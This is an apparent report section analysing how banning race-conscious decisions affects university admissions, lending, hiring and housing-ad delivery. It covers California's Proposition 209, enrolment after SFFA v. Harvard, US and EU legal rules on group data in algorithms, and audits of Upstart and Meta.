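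### How California's campuses changed their weights

Proposition 209, which California voters passed in November 1996, barred the state's public universities from using race in admissions. After legal challenges, it first affected the class that entered in 1998. *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on College Admissions Policies* (Antonovics and Backes, 2014) uses University of California administrative records to estimate how the university's campuses responded. *Essays on the Impacts of Affirmative Action* (Backes, 2012) includes an earlier version of the study, written with Antonovics and Valerie Ramey, that gives figures for each campus.

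The chapter covers all of the roughly 286,000 first-year applicants to the eight campuses from 1995 to 2000. At Berkeley, the admission rate for minority applicants fell from 52% to 25%, while the rate for everyone else fell from 32% to 28%. At UCLA, the minority rate fell from 47% to 25% and the rate for everyone else from 38% to 32%. Riverside, the least selective campus, admitted over 80% of both groups before and after. The best-qualified minority students kept applying to Berkeley and UCLA despite their lower chances, but those with mid-range qualifications turned to less selective campuses.

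These admission rates are observed, but the weights each campus gave to an applicant's characteristics have to be estimated by fitting a model of who got in. The table shows how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chance of admission at three campuses, in percentage points, with the others held constant. The first figure in each cell is for 1995–1997 and the second is for 1998–2000.

| Characteristic | Berkeley | UCLA | Davis |
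|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging to an under-represented minority | 42, 11 | 36, 10 | 30, 7 |
| SAT maths score one standard deviation higher | 10, 5 | 9, 6 | 9, 7 |
| SAT verbal score one standard deviation higher | 14, 10 | 16, 13 | 9, 9 |
| High-school grades one standard deviation higher | 14, 16 | 19, 18 | 18, 22 |
| A parent with a college degree | −3, −3 | −3, −5 | −2, −5 |

The explicit advantage for minority applicants mostly disappeared. The remaining advantage could mean that some admissions officers kept favouring minority applicants, consciously or not. It could also reflect information that admissions officers had and the researchers didn't, such as essays.

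The other changes are broadly consistent with β + θγ. A high maths score and a college-educated parent were the clearest signs that an applicant did not belong to a minority. High-school grades were only very weakly related to race, and they predicted first-year college grades at least as well as test scores did. A campus that wanted more minority students without lowering its academic standards would therefore put less weight on maths scores and more on high-school grades, as Berkeley and Davis did.

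To see how much this helped, Backes and his co-authors used the fitted model to predict admissions with the racial advantage set to zero throughout. With the old weights, Berkeley would have admitted 10.7% of minority applicants and 33% of the others. With the new weights, the figures were 12.1% and 27.6%, a relative gain of nearly seven points for minority applicants. They had lost about 31 points when the explicit advantage ended, so on these figures the new weights made up a little over a fifth of the loss. The published article describes the effect more favorably, as offsetting the fall in minority admission rates "substantially (though far from completely)".

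An optimising algorithm would have changed the weights differently. If Berkeley had added a multiple of γ to its old formula, the five-point cut to the weight on maths scores would have come with about seven more points against applicants whose parents had degrees and a slight increase in the weight on verbal scores. Instead, the weight on parental education hardly moved and the weight on verbal scores fell by four points. Davis came closer to the predicted ratio between maths scores and parental education, though its extra weight on grades needs another explanation. The fitted model is only an approximation, but people who read files, follow guidelines and answer to a university's governing board have no particular reason to choose an optimal formula.

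### Which applicants lost places

The ban hurt minority applicants as a group by ending their explicit advantage. The new weights separately redistributed places within each group. Antonovics and Backes find that the new weights hurt students with relatively strong academic credentials and relatively affluent, educated parents, among both minority and non-minority applicants.

In their chapter, Backes and his co-authors simulate this redistribution at Berkeley by applying the old and new weights to the same applicants. They hold each group's admission rate at its level after the ban, so about 2,800 minority applicants and 17,000 others get in under either set of weights, though they are not all the same individuals.

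| Predicted to be admitted to Berkeley | Minority, old weights | Minority, new weights | Others, old weights | Others, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT maths | 656 | 644 | 706 | 699 |
| SAT verbal | 654 | 640 | 693 | 683 |
| High-school grade average | 4.09 | 4.16 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| A parent with a college degree | 55.5% | 49.8% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| Parental income | $60,600 | $56,100 | $74,900 | $71,500 |
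| Predicted first-year college grade average | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 3.28 |

The minority applicants who lost in this comparison match the description of masked candidates. When a rule can't use race, a Black student with a high maths score and two graduate parents looks more like a typical white or Asian applicant. Before the ban, Berkeley gave such a student the same explicit advantage as any other Black applicant. The ban removed that advantage, and the attempt to compensate minority applicants for its loss made the student's position slightly worse. The weights meant to help minority applicants also helped white and Asian students from poorer families.

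The new weights changed the mix of minority students only slightly, lowering their average maths score by 12 points on a 200 to 800 scale and the share with a graduate parent by about six percentage points. Averages can hide a larger number of individual swaps, and neither version of the study reports how many minority applicants the new weights displaced. The ban itself had a far larger effect, cutting Berkeley's predicted minority admissions roughly in half.

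Predicted college grades did not fall at Berkeley. Fryer and colleagues estimated a large loss, but for a simulated college that had to keep the diversity it would have had by using race. Berkeley recovered only part of the diversity it had lost, and the first part of a gap can be closed with the smallest loss in predicted grades. Berkeley also appears to have found a change that helped minority applicants without lowering predicted grades, which would have been impossible if it had already been maximising them. Either its old weights were not the best for maximising predicted grades, or it also cared about qualities that test scores capture and first-year grades don't.

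### Whether students worked less

The discussion so far has treated applicants' qualifications as fixed, but Fryer and colleagues also model students who choose how hard to work before they apply. A blind rule awards some places for traits that studying cannot change, so extra effort raises the chance of admission less than it would under explicit preferences. In their model, students of every race respond by working less, and the losses from blind affirmative action are larger in the long run than at first.

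California provides a test because its campuses reduced the weight on maths scores and several raised the weight on grades. Backes and his co-authors compared SAT takers in California with those in states without a ban, using the high-school classes of 1994–1995 and 1999–2000. Californians' verbal scores rose by 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations relative to the rest of the country, only a few points on the SAT scale. Their grades rose or fell slightly, depending on whether the analysis allowed for existing trends in each state.

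Eighth-grade maths scores in California fell more, by about 0.12 standard deviations. That is consistent with maths mattering less for admission, but those pupils were four years away from applying, and the state was changing its school system at the same time. The researchers found no consistent change in the racial gap and could not reproduce an earlier finding that the gap in SAT scores had widened. In a separate article, *The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation*, Antonovics and Backes returned to college-bound students and again concluded that achievement had changed very little.

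Evidence from the opposite policy change suggests a larger response. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2020), in *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital*, studied a Supreme Court ruling that allowed three states to use race again, and found that racial gaps in school achievement narrowed afterward. This doesn't confirm the mechanism in Fryer and colleagues' model, because restoring an explicit preference raises minority students' chances of getting in, which could encourage them to work harder whether or not the blind rule had rewarded effort too little.

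### Enrolment since the 2023 ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, decided on 29 June 2023, the Supreme Court extended the ban to private colleges and to the whole country. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if it bears on a personal quality or ability that they would bring. Admissions readers are not allowed to reward race itself, but they can learn an applicant's race from an essay, so admissions are not always blind in practice.

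Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard*, followed more than 12 million students who left high school between 2021 and 2024. Their data include test scores and neighbourhood income, and cover about 95% of domestic entrants to highly selective colleges. In the first year after the ruling, high-achieving minority students who went to college were up to 10 percentage points less likely to enter a highly selective one. The researchers used states with older bans as a comparison group and estimate that the minority share of new students at highly selective colleges fell by four to five percentage points, or about 18%. The minority share at selective public colleges fell by about one point.

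Many of the affected students went to less selective colleges, whose students graduate at lower rates and earn less afterwards. Backes had found a similar pattern after the earlier state bans, when most of the minority students whom the top public campuses no longer took went to other public campuses. This "cascade" helps explain why national totals can rise while elite colleges become less diverse. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, more Black and Hispanic students enrolled at four-year universities in autumn 2024 than a year earlier, and their numbers among new students at states' leading public universities rose by 6%. But Black enrolment fell or stayed flat at nearly all of the 85 colleges that accept at most a quarter of applicants.

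Bloem and colleagues also looked for signs that colleges had begun to favour poorer applicants instead. They found that top-scoring white and Asian students from lower-income neighbourhoods became modestly more likely to enter the most elite private colleges. Such students gain from a blind rule that treats low income as a proxy for minority status, so the finding resembles what happened in California. But at highly selective colleges, the share of entrants from lower-income neighbourhoods rose by only about one percentage point.

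Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, used federal data for 2018 to 2024 and found the racial shift but no increase in the share of poorer students. At highly selective private colleges, the Black share of first-year students fell by 1.8 percentage points, almost a third of its earlier level. The Hispanic share fell by 1.7 points, and the white share rose by 2.0 points. The share of students receiving Pell Grants, the main federal aid for poorer students, fell by one point.

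The two studies may disagree partly because they measure poverty differently. Snider counts students who received aid. The federal government released its aid form for the 2024–25 academic year three months late and with technical faults, and first-time applications for aid dropped by about 12%. A poor student who never completed the form would look better off in Snider's data but not in neighbourhood data. On either measure, the colleges did not make the large shift towards social background that the best blind rule would require if they still valued diversity as much as before. Their first-year behaviour looks closer to deleting race and accepting most of the consequences.

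### The second and third years

Later figures come from colleges' own announcements, which record who enrolled but not who applied or what their qualifications were.

The declines continued in autumn 2025. *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of 20 selective colleges. At almost all of them, Black students made up a smaller share of new entrants than in 2023, and at some the share was as low as 2%. *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (Bloomberg, 2026) covered 27 elite colleges and found that the Black share of students was lower at 25 of them and Hispanic enrolment was lower at 21.

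Harvard, the defendant in the case, has reported a lower share of Black students every year since the ruling. The share was 18% in the last class admitted before the ruling, then 14%, 11.5% and, in autumn 2026, 9.3% (Muir, 2026, *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*). Harvard's Asian American share rose from 37% to 43.2% over the last three classes. Duke's Black share fell from 7% to 5% in 2026 (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026, *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*), and Black and Hispanic enrollment fell again at Johns Hopkins (Wolfe, 2026, *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University*). But the Black share rose at Princeton and Columbia in the same year (Cane, 2026, *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale*).

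A single change to an admissions formula should show up mostly in the first class, so it does not easily explain a steady fall over three years. Fewer minority students may be applying or accepting offers, and colleges may be changing other policies. In *The complex ramifications of Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, Park (2026) points to test requirements, since most institutions that require the SAT or ACT saw notable declines in diversity. In the formula above, a test requirement restores weight to a trait that counts against minority applicants through γ.

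Simple comparisons with 2023 can also mislead. Snider found that more and less selective colleges had different demographic trends before the ruling and adjusted for this, but the announcements don't. Changes in how many students report their race add further uncertainty. In Harvard's newest class, 9% did not state a race or ethnicity, and at the University of California, the number of applicants who did not state their race grew substantially after Proposition 209.

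### Removing race from a ranking algorithm

Unlike enrolment figures, a simulation can show how a particular applicant would have fared if the college had known their race, because it can rank the same applicants with and without that information. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) did this with real applications and an algorithm that picks out promising files for human reviewers. Removing race from the algorithm's inputs made the top-ranked pool less diverse and barely improved its academic qualifications.

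The simulation has no diversity requirement, so it tests the effect of deleting S rather than the effect of a blind parity rule. As in the earlier tests of deleting S, group rates changed much more than accuracy did, probably because many applicants near the top of a selective college's pool have similar qualifications.

An earlier version of the work, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), finds that an individual applicant's rank depends to a large degree on chance in model training under every policy. An applicant who drops out of the top group when race is removed might also have dropped out if the college had retrained the same model. The simulation does not model the final choice, which human readers would make after reading the essays.

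## Observation: lending, advertising and hiring under legal limits

Lenders, employers and advertising platforms, unlike colleges, can face both a legal ban on using group membership and liability for unequal results. The law treats three acts separately: reading S in a decision, using S to train or test a rule, and choosing features because they stand in for S. A blind parity rule avoids the first but depends on the other two.

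### Reading membership in the decision

US credit law is clearest about the use of group membership in lending decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. A lender who weighs any of these when judging an application normally commits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes exceptions. A lender may use age in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", and may ask about marital status to establish its legal rights over a loan.

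A further exception covers special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise be refused or offered worse terms. A for-profit lender could once reserve such a programme for Black applicants or for women. The Bureau's new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) explains. The change removed the clearest legal way to use an attribute-aware rule in commercial lending.

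Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employment decisions based on race or sex, and its 1991 amendment rules out separate test cutoffs for each group. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) applies the principle broadly. Its examples of unlawful practices include requiring at least two minority candidates on every interview list, and using sex or race as a tiebreaker between contractors without meeting the strict tests that courts apply. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes the memo as non-binding, so the memo is evidence of how the government reads the law rather than of what courts have decided.

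### Liability for unequal effects

A lender who ignores S can still face a disparate-impact claim. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, stress that showing a gap between groups is only the first step of such a claim. The defendant can then justify the practice with a legitimate business reason, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. This last step gives lenders a reason to look for blind rules with smaller gaps.

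The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. Regulation B, which implements the act, had recognised them since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that recognition in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July.

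The dispute is mainly about wording. The Bureau points out that the housing law forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to an effect, while the credit act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The plaintiffs challenging the rule reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

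Each side has a weak point. In 2015 the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second housing provision that does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that this provision comes with an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if such claims did not exist, and that the credit act has nothing comparable. The CFPB's opponents rely on a few brief court decisions. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit act without analysing its text, and two more have assumed without deciding that the act allows them.

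The Bureau also worries that liability for effects pushes lenders to balance their results by race, which may be unconstitutional. Some commenters on the proposal replied that the number of loans isn't fixed, so a lender can help one group without hurting another. That is true of an aware lender who makes more loans, but a blind lender who has to close a gap may still find it cheapest to refuse people, as in the long-shot pool, where both groups lost loans.

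Two pending lawsuits challenge the revised rule, which applies unless a court sets it aside. Fair-housing groups and two companies that analyse lending models filed the first in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, as announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

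Other laws still impose liability for discriminatory effects. The federal housing law covers mortgages, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is a legal objection to having to satisfy blindness and parity at once.

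### Using membership to train and test a rule

US law is much less clear about using group membership only in training. Congress amended the credit act in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves for discrimination, which suggests that measuring a gap is acceptable. During the recent rulemaking, lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race from names and addresses to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws involved.

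The CFPB's reasoning elsewhere in the rule is not reassuring for those lenders. It describes fair-lending analysis as something lenders are forced to do because they can be held liable for effects, and as a step towards changing outcomes because of race. The legal risk seems to begin when a lender changes a model because of the analysis's results.

The leading case on making such changes is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because white and Hispanic candidates would have been promoted but no Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, which the city could have defended only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

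Xiang and Raji describe two readings of the case. On the broad reading, correcting an algorithm after seeing its results by race may be illegal. On the narrow one, the Court was responding to firefighters who had spent time and money preparing for a test, which rarely happens with an algorithm. The opinion gives the narrow reading some support because it lets employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

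That distinction favours a bank that adjusts its model on past customers' files before it scores any new applicant. A bank that scored this month's applicants and then rescored them because of the gap between groups would be much closer to New Haven's position. The Supreme Court has not said how *Ricci* applies to training a model, and Lipton and colleagues' doubts about whether it is legal to use group membership only in training remain unresolved.

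Xiang and Raji also question whether "disparate treatment" is the right concept for an algorithm, because the legal test depends on intent, which they argue an algorithm cannot have. But its designers can have intent, and a written parity requirement is good evidence of what they intended.

European law addresses training and testing directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, which covers using sensitive data to find and correct bias. Under *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk AI systems may "exceptionally" process such data where strictly necessary. The original act already allowed this. The amendment extends the permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them as well as those that build them.

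Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several demanding conditions for this permission: synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. While the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the permission narrow, the National Law Review reports.

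The duty to delete group labels is more compatible with using them only in training than with an aware rule, which would need each new applicant's group. The duty also makes later monitoring harder. If the mix of applicants changes a year after a bank deletes its labels, the bank will have to collect new ones or estimate the gap between groups without them.

"Sensitive" here refers to the special categories in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. A bank that wants to measure a gap between men and women therefore doesn't need Article 4a, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. The amendment also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, which now start in 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so companies have permission to correct bias before those duties apply to them.

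### Choosing proxies to reach parity

Under the Bureau's new commentary, neutral lending criteria are lawful even if they affect groups unequally, unless they are proxies that the lender designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. Because the exception includes "advantaging", it also covers a lender who uses a proxy to help a disadvantaged group.

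The Department of Justice memo uses almost the same language and also objects to criteria chosen because they correlate with a protected trait. For example, a scholarship for first-generation students or underserved areas is suspect if its purpose is to raise a racial group's participation. A scholarship based on financial hardship is acceptable if the organisation has no demographic goal. Identical programmes could therefore be lawful at one organisation and unlawful at another, depending on why each organisation adopted them.

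The best blind parity rule is hard to defend on this reading, because its thresholds depend on predicted group membership. The reward for long hair in Lipton and colleagues' artificial hiring data would be hard to describe as anything but a proxy chosen to advantage a group. A lender who only deletes S doesn't have this problem. A lender who compares two equally accurate models and picks the one with the smaller gap is somewhere in between.

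Courts may not accept the government's reading. Federal appeals courts have upheld school admissions policies that used neutral criteria partly to increase diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to review those decisions. The memo also advises organisations to evaluate rigorously whether their neutral criteria are proxies for race or sex, which they cannot do without data on race or sex.

| Act | US credit | US employment | EU AI Act, Article 4a |
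|---|---|---|---|
| Reading S when deciding | Barred, with exceptions such as age in a sound scoring system | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Not covered; equality law applies |
| Using S to train or test | Testing encouraged in 1996; no clear rule on changing the model | Contested since *Ricci* | Allowed if strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| Choosing proxies to reach parity | Unlawful in the Bureau's view if meant to advantage a group | Unlawful in the Justice Department's view; contested | Not covered |

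A credit-card lender with a large racial gap used to have a federal reason to look for a fairer blind model. Since the change in US policy, it has less federal reason to look and faces some risk if it acts on what it finds.

### Upstart's search for a fairer model

The best-documented search of this kind took place at Upstart, a US company whose model assesses personal loan applications for partner banks. The model uses education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared quotes for otherwise identical borrowers who had attended different colleges. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

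Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model as an independent monitor. Between 2021 and 2024, the firm published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. Because Upstart had no record of applicants' race, the monitor inferred it from names and addresses. It compared approval rates and prices across groups, then looked for alternative models that predicted default about as well but had smaller gaps. Any such model would be a blind rule, because the monitor would use inferred race only to build and compare candidates.

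The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, by enough to matter in practice, and it found other models with narrower gaps. The final report ended in an impasse because the monitor and the company could not agree on how much predictive accuracy Upstart should have to give up for a fairer model. A lender's fairness-accuracy frontier shows how much accuracy is lost for each point of parity gained, but it can't settle who should bear that loss. The law on less discriminatory alternatives has never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up for a given gain in parity.

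Earlier figures from Upstart show why the choice of comparison matters. In 2019 the Bureau published the company's results against a conventional lending model. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower, and approvals rose 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Every group gained, which is leveling up in the plain sense, but such gains need not narrow the gaps between groups. If a conventional model approved 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, raising both rates by a quarter would give 50% and 37.5%. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 12.5.

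The group figures also don't show which applicants would gain or lose under an alternative model. Suppose that a lender approves 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and that a fairer model would approve 330. Under the fairer model, 30 people could gain a loan and nobody lose one, or 90 could gain and 60 lose, with the 60 being Black applicants whose education and work history look typical of white applicants. The approval rate is the same in both cases. An audit that relies on inferred race can also miss some of these 60 people, because it may count them mostly as white.

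A monitor could answer this question fairly easily by running both models on the same applicants and counting the reversals in each group. It would still need to know some applicants' race to be sure who was affected.

### Meta's system for housing ads

In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly because its algorithm delivered housing ads unevenly by race and sex even within the audience an advertiser had chosen. To settle the case, Meta built the Variance Reduction System and began applying it to housing ads in January 2023.

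Once enough people have seen an ad, Meta's system compares them with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. If the makeup of the two groups differs, a controller adjusts the ad's bids for the next viewers, and the system measures again. Meta says the controller works from these totals and does not receive an individual's estimated race.

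The settlement set numerical targets, which makes it unusually close to the parity requirements in the theory. The targets limit variance, which for two groups is the difference between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the people who saw the ad. If women were 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of viewers, the variance would be 8%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside company, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance. Court oversight was to run until June 2026.

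These targets apply to ads rather than to individual people, so an ad can meet them while a particular Black user sees fewer housing ads than before. The 19% of ads allowed to miss the race target could include the most valuable ones. The targets also don't measure the drop in total viewers found in the external tests described earlier.

Masked users are harder to trace in advertising than in lending. If an ad has reached too few Black users, showing it to a Black woman whom Meta's totals count mostly as white barely improves the measured racial mix, so correcting that mix does little to bring the ad to her. Nobody outside Meta can tell how often this happens, and Meta would need users' true race to find out.

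Federal policy has changed considerably since the settlement. In 2022 the Justice Department required the company to estimate race and adjust its results until the groups were close to parity. In 2025 it warned organisations with federal funding that an "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking the law. The two documents concern different laws and organisations, but a company trying to comply with both would struggle to find a common principle.

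### When hiding membership removes an advantage

Hiding S protects the disadvantaged group only where knowing S would count against its members. People usually defend blindness as such a protection, but it removes a benefit wherever knowing S would count in the group's favour.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women share a profile, and 72% of the men and 82% of the women would repay a loan. A bank that doesn't know their sex can use only the average repayment rate, 77%. If it requires at least 80%, hiding sex hurts the women, because the bank refuses all 100 people when it would otherwise have lent to the women. If it requires at least 75%, hiding sex helps the men, because the bank lends to everyone when it would otherwise have refused the men.

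In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) trained credit models on a large public dataset from an international online lender and simulated three kinds of law. The first lets a lender collect and use gender, the second lets it collect gender but not use it in the model, and the third forbids both, as US law largely does outside mortgages. Women in these data were better borrowers than their other recorded features suggested.

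Forbidding the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. Machine-learning models discriminated less and predicted better than traditional statistical ones. Removing gender caused harm in the traditional models by omitting a variable that mattered, and in the machine-learning models by changing which other features the training procedure built and selected.

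Some remedies worked without giving the model an applicant's recorded gender. Kelley and colleagues rebalanced the numbers of men and women in the training data, or used gender to choose the model's settings, and both methods reduced discrimination, with varying trade-offs. Inferring each applicant's gender from the other features reduced it further, with almost no loss of predictive quality and a slight rise in profit. This last remedy is also the most exposed to the legal objections to proxies, and it would help a woman only if her other features were typical of women.

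These are simulations on past loans, so they can't show how applicants or competing lenders would respond. Deleting sex hurt women here because being a woman raised the predicted chance of repaying a loan. It had the opposite effect in Höltgen and Oliver's income example, where being a woman lowered the predicted chance of a high income and deleting sex nearly doubled women's selection rate. A legislator can't know which effect a ban will have without looking at the data.

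### Anonymous résumés

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised trial in France that found the same effect among human recruiters. In 2009 and 2010 the French public employment service invited firms that were filling vacancies to take part, and about six in ten agreed. The service then randomly assigned each participating firm to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés with the name, address, sex, age and photograph removed.

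The researchers compared minority candidates, who came from immigrant backgrounds or lived in deprived areas, with everyone else.

| Résumés received | Minority candidates interviewed | Other candidates interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| With names | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Anonymous | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |

Anonymizing résumés widened a gap of two or three percentage points to about 12, although it was meant to close the gap. Résumés were assigned to firms at random, so differences between the firms are unlikely to explain the result.

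Behaghel and colleagues offer two complementary explanations. First, the participating firms had volunteered, and they had treated minority candidates better than the firms that declined did, so they had little discrimination for anonymity to prevent. Second, a recruiter who knows that a candidate grew up in a deprived area may be more forgiving about a period of unemployment or a lack of experience. Without the name and address, the recruiter counts these weaknesses fully against the candidate.

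In the report's terms, these recruiters had been applying an attribute-aware rule with a lower threshold for minority candidates, and anonymity replaced it with a blind rule. Because the recruiters had no parity requirement to meet, the harm came from losing information about group membership rather than from a search for proxies.

The trial does not show what anonymity would do at firms that discriminate, since those firms are the least likely to volunteer. *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (Åslund and Skans, 2012) reports more favourable results from a non-randomised comparison of public-sector hiring in the Swedish city of Gothenburg. Women and candidates of non-Western origin were both more likely to reach an interview under the anonymous procedure, though only women also received more job offers. Together, the two studies suggest that a compulsory policy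 could help candidates at some firms and hurt them at others, and that a voluntary policy is likely to attract the firms where it would help least.

### Whether people want blind algorithms

Laws against reading S reflect a common moral view. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tested how firmly people hold this view by asking members of the US public, technology workers and lawyers about algorithms that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Most respondents initially opposed letting such an algorithm use race or gender.

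The researchers then randomly chose some respondents to first read a short passage explaining that a blind algorithm could lead to more detention of Black defendants or, in the version about gender, of women. This can happen for the same reason as in the lending example. If women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, an algorithm that can't see gender overestimates women's risk of reoffending.

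Support for using race or gender was substantially higher among respondents who had read the passage. This was true in all three groups, including lawyers, who might have been expected to treat blindness as a matter of principle. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people favour blindness because they expect it to help disadvantaged groups, and will give it up when they learn that it may not.

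The passage described only one side, and a stronger case for blindness might have moved opinion back. Respondents also learned how blindness would affect a whole group, but they did not have to judge a blind rule that reduces detention among women on average while detaining some women because their records look like men's.
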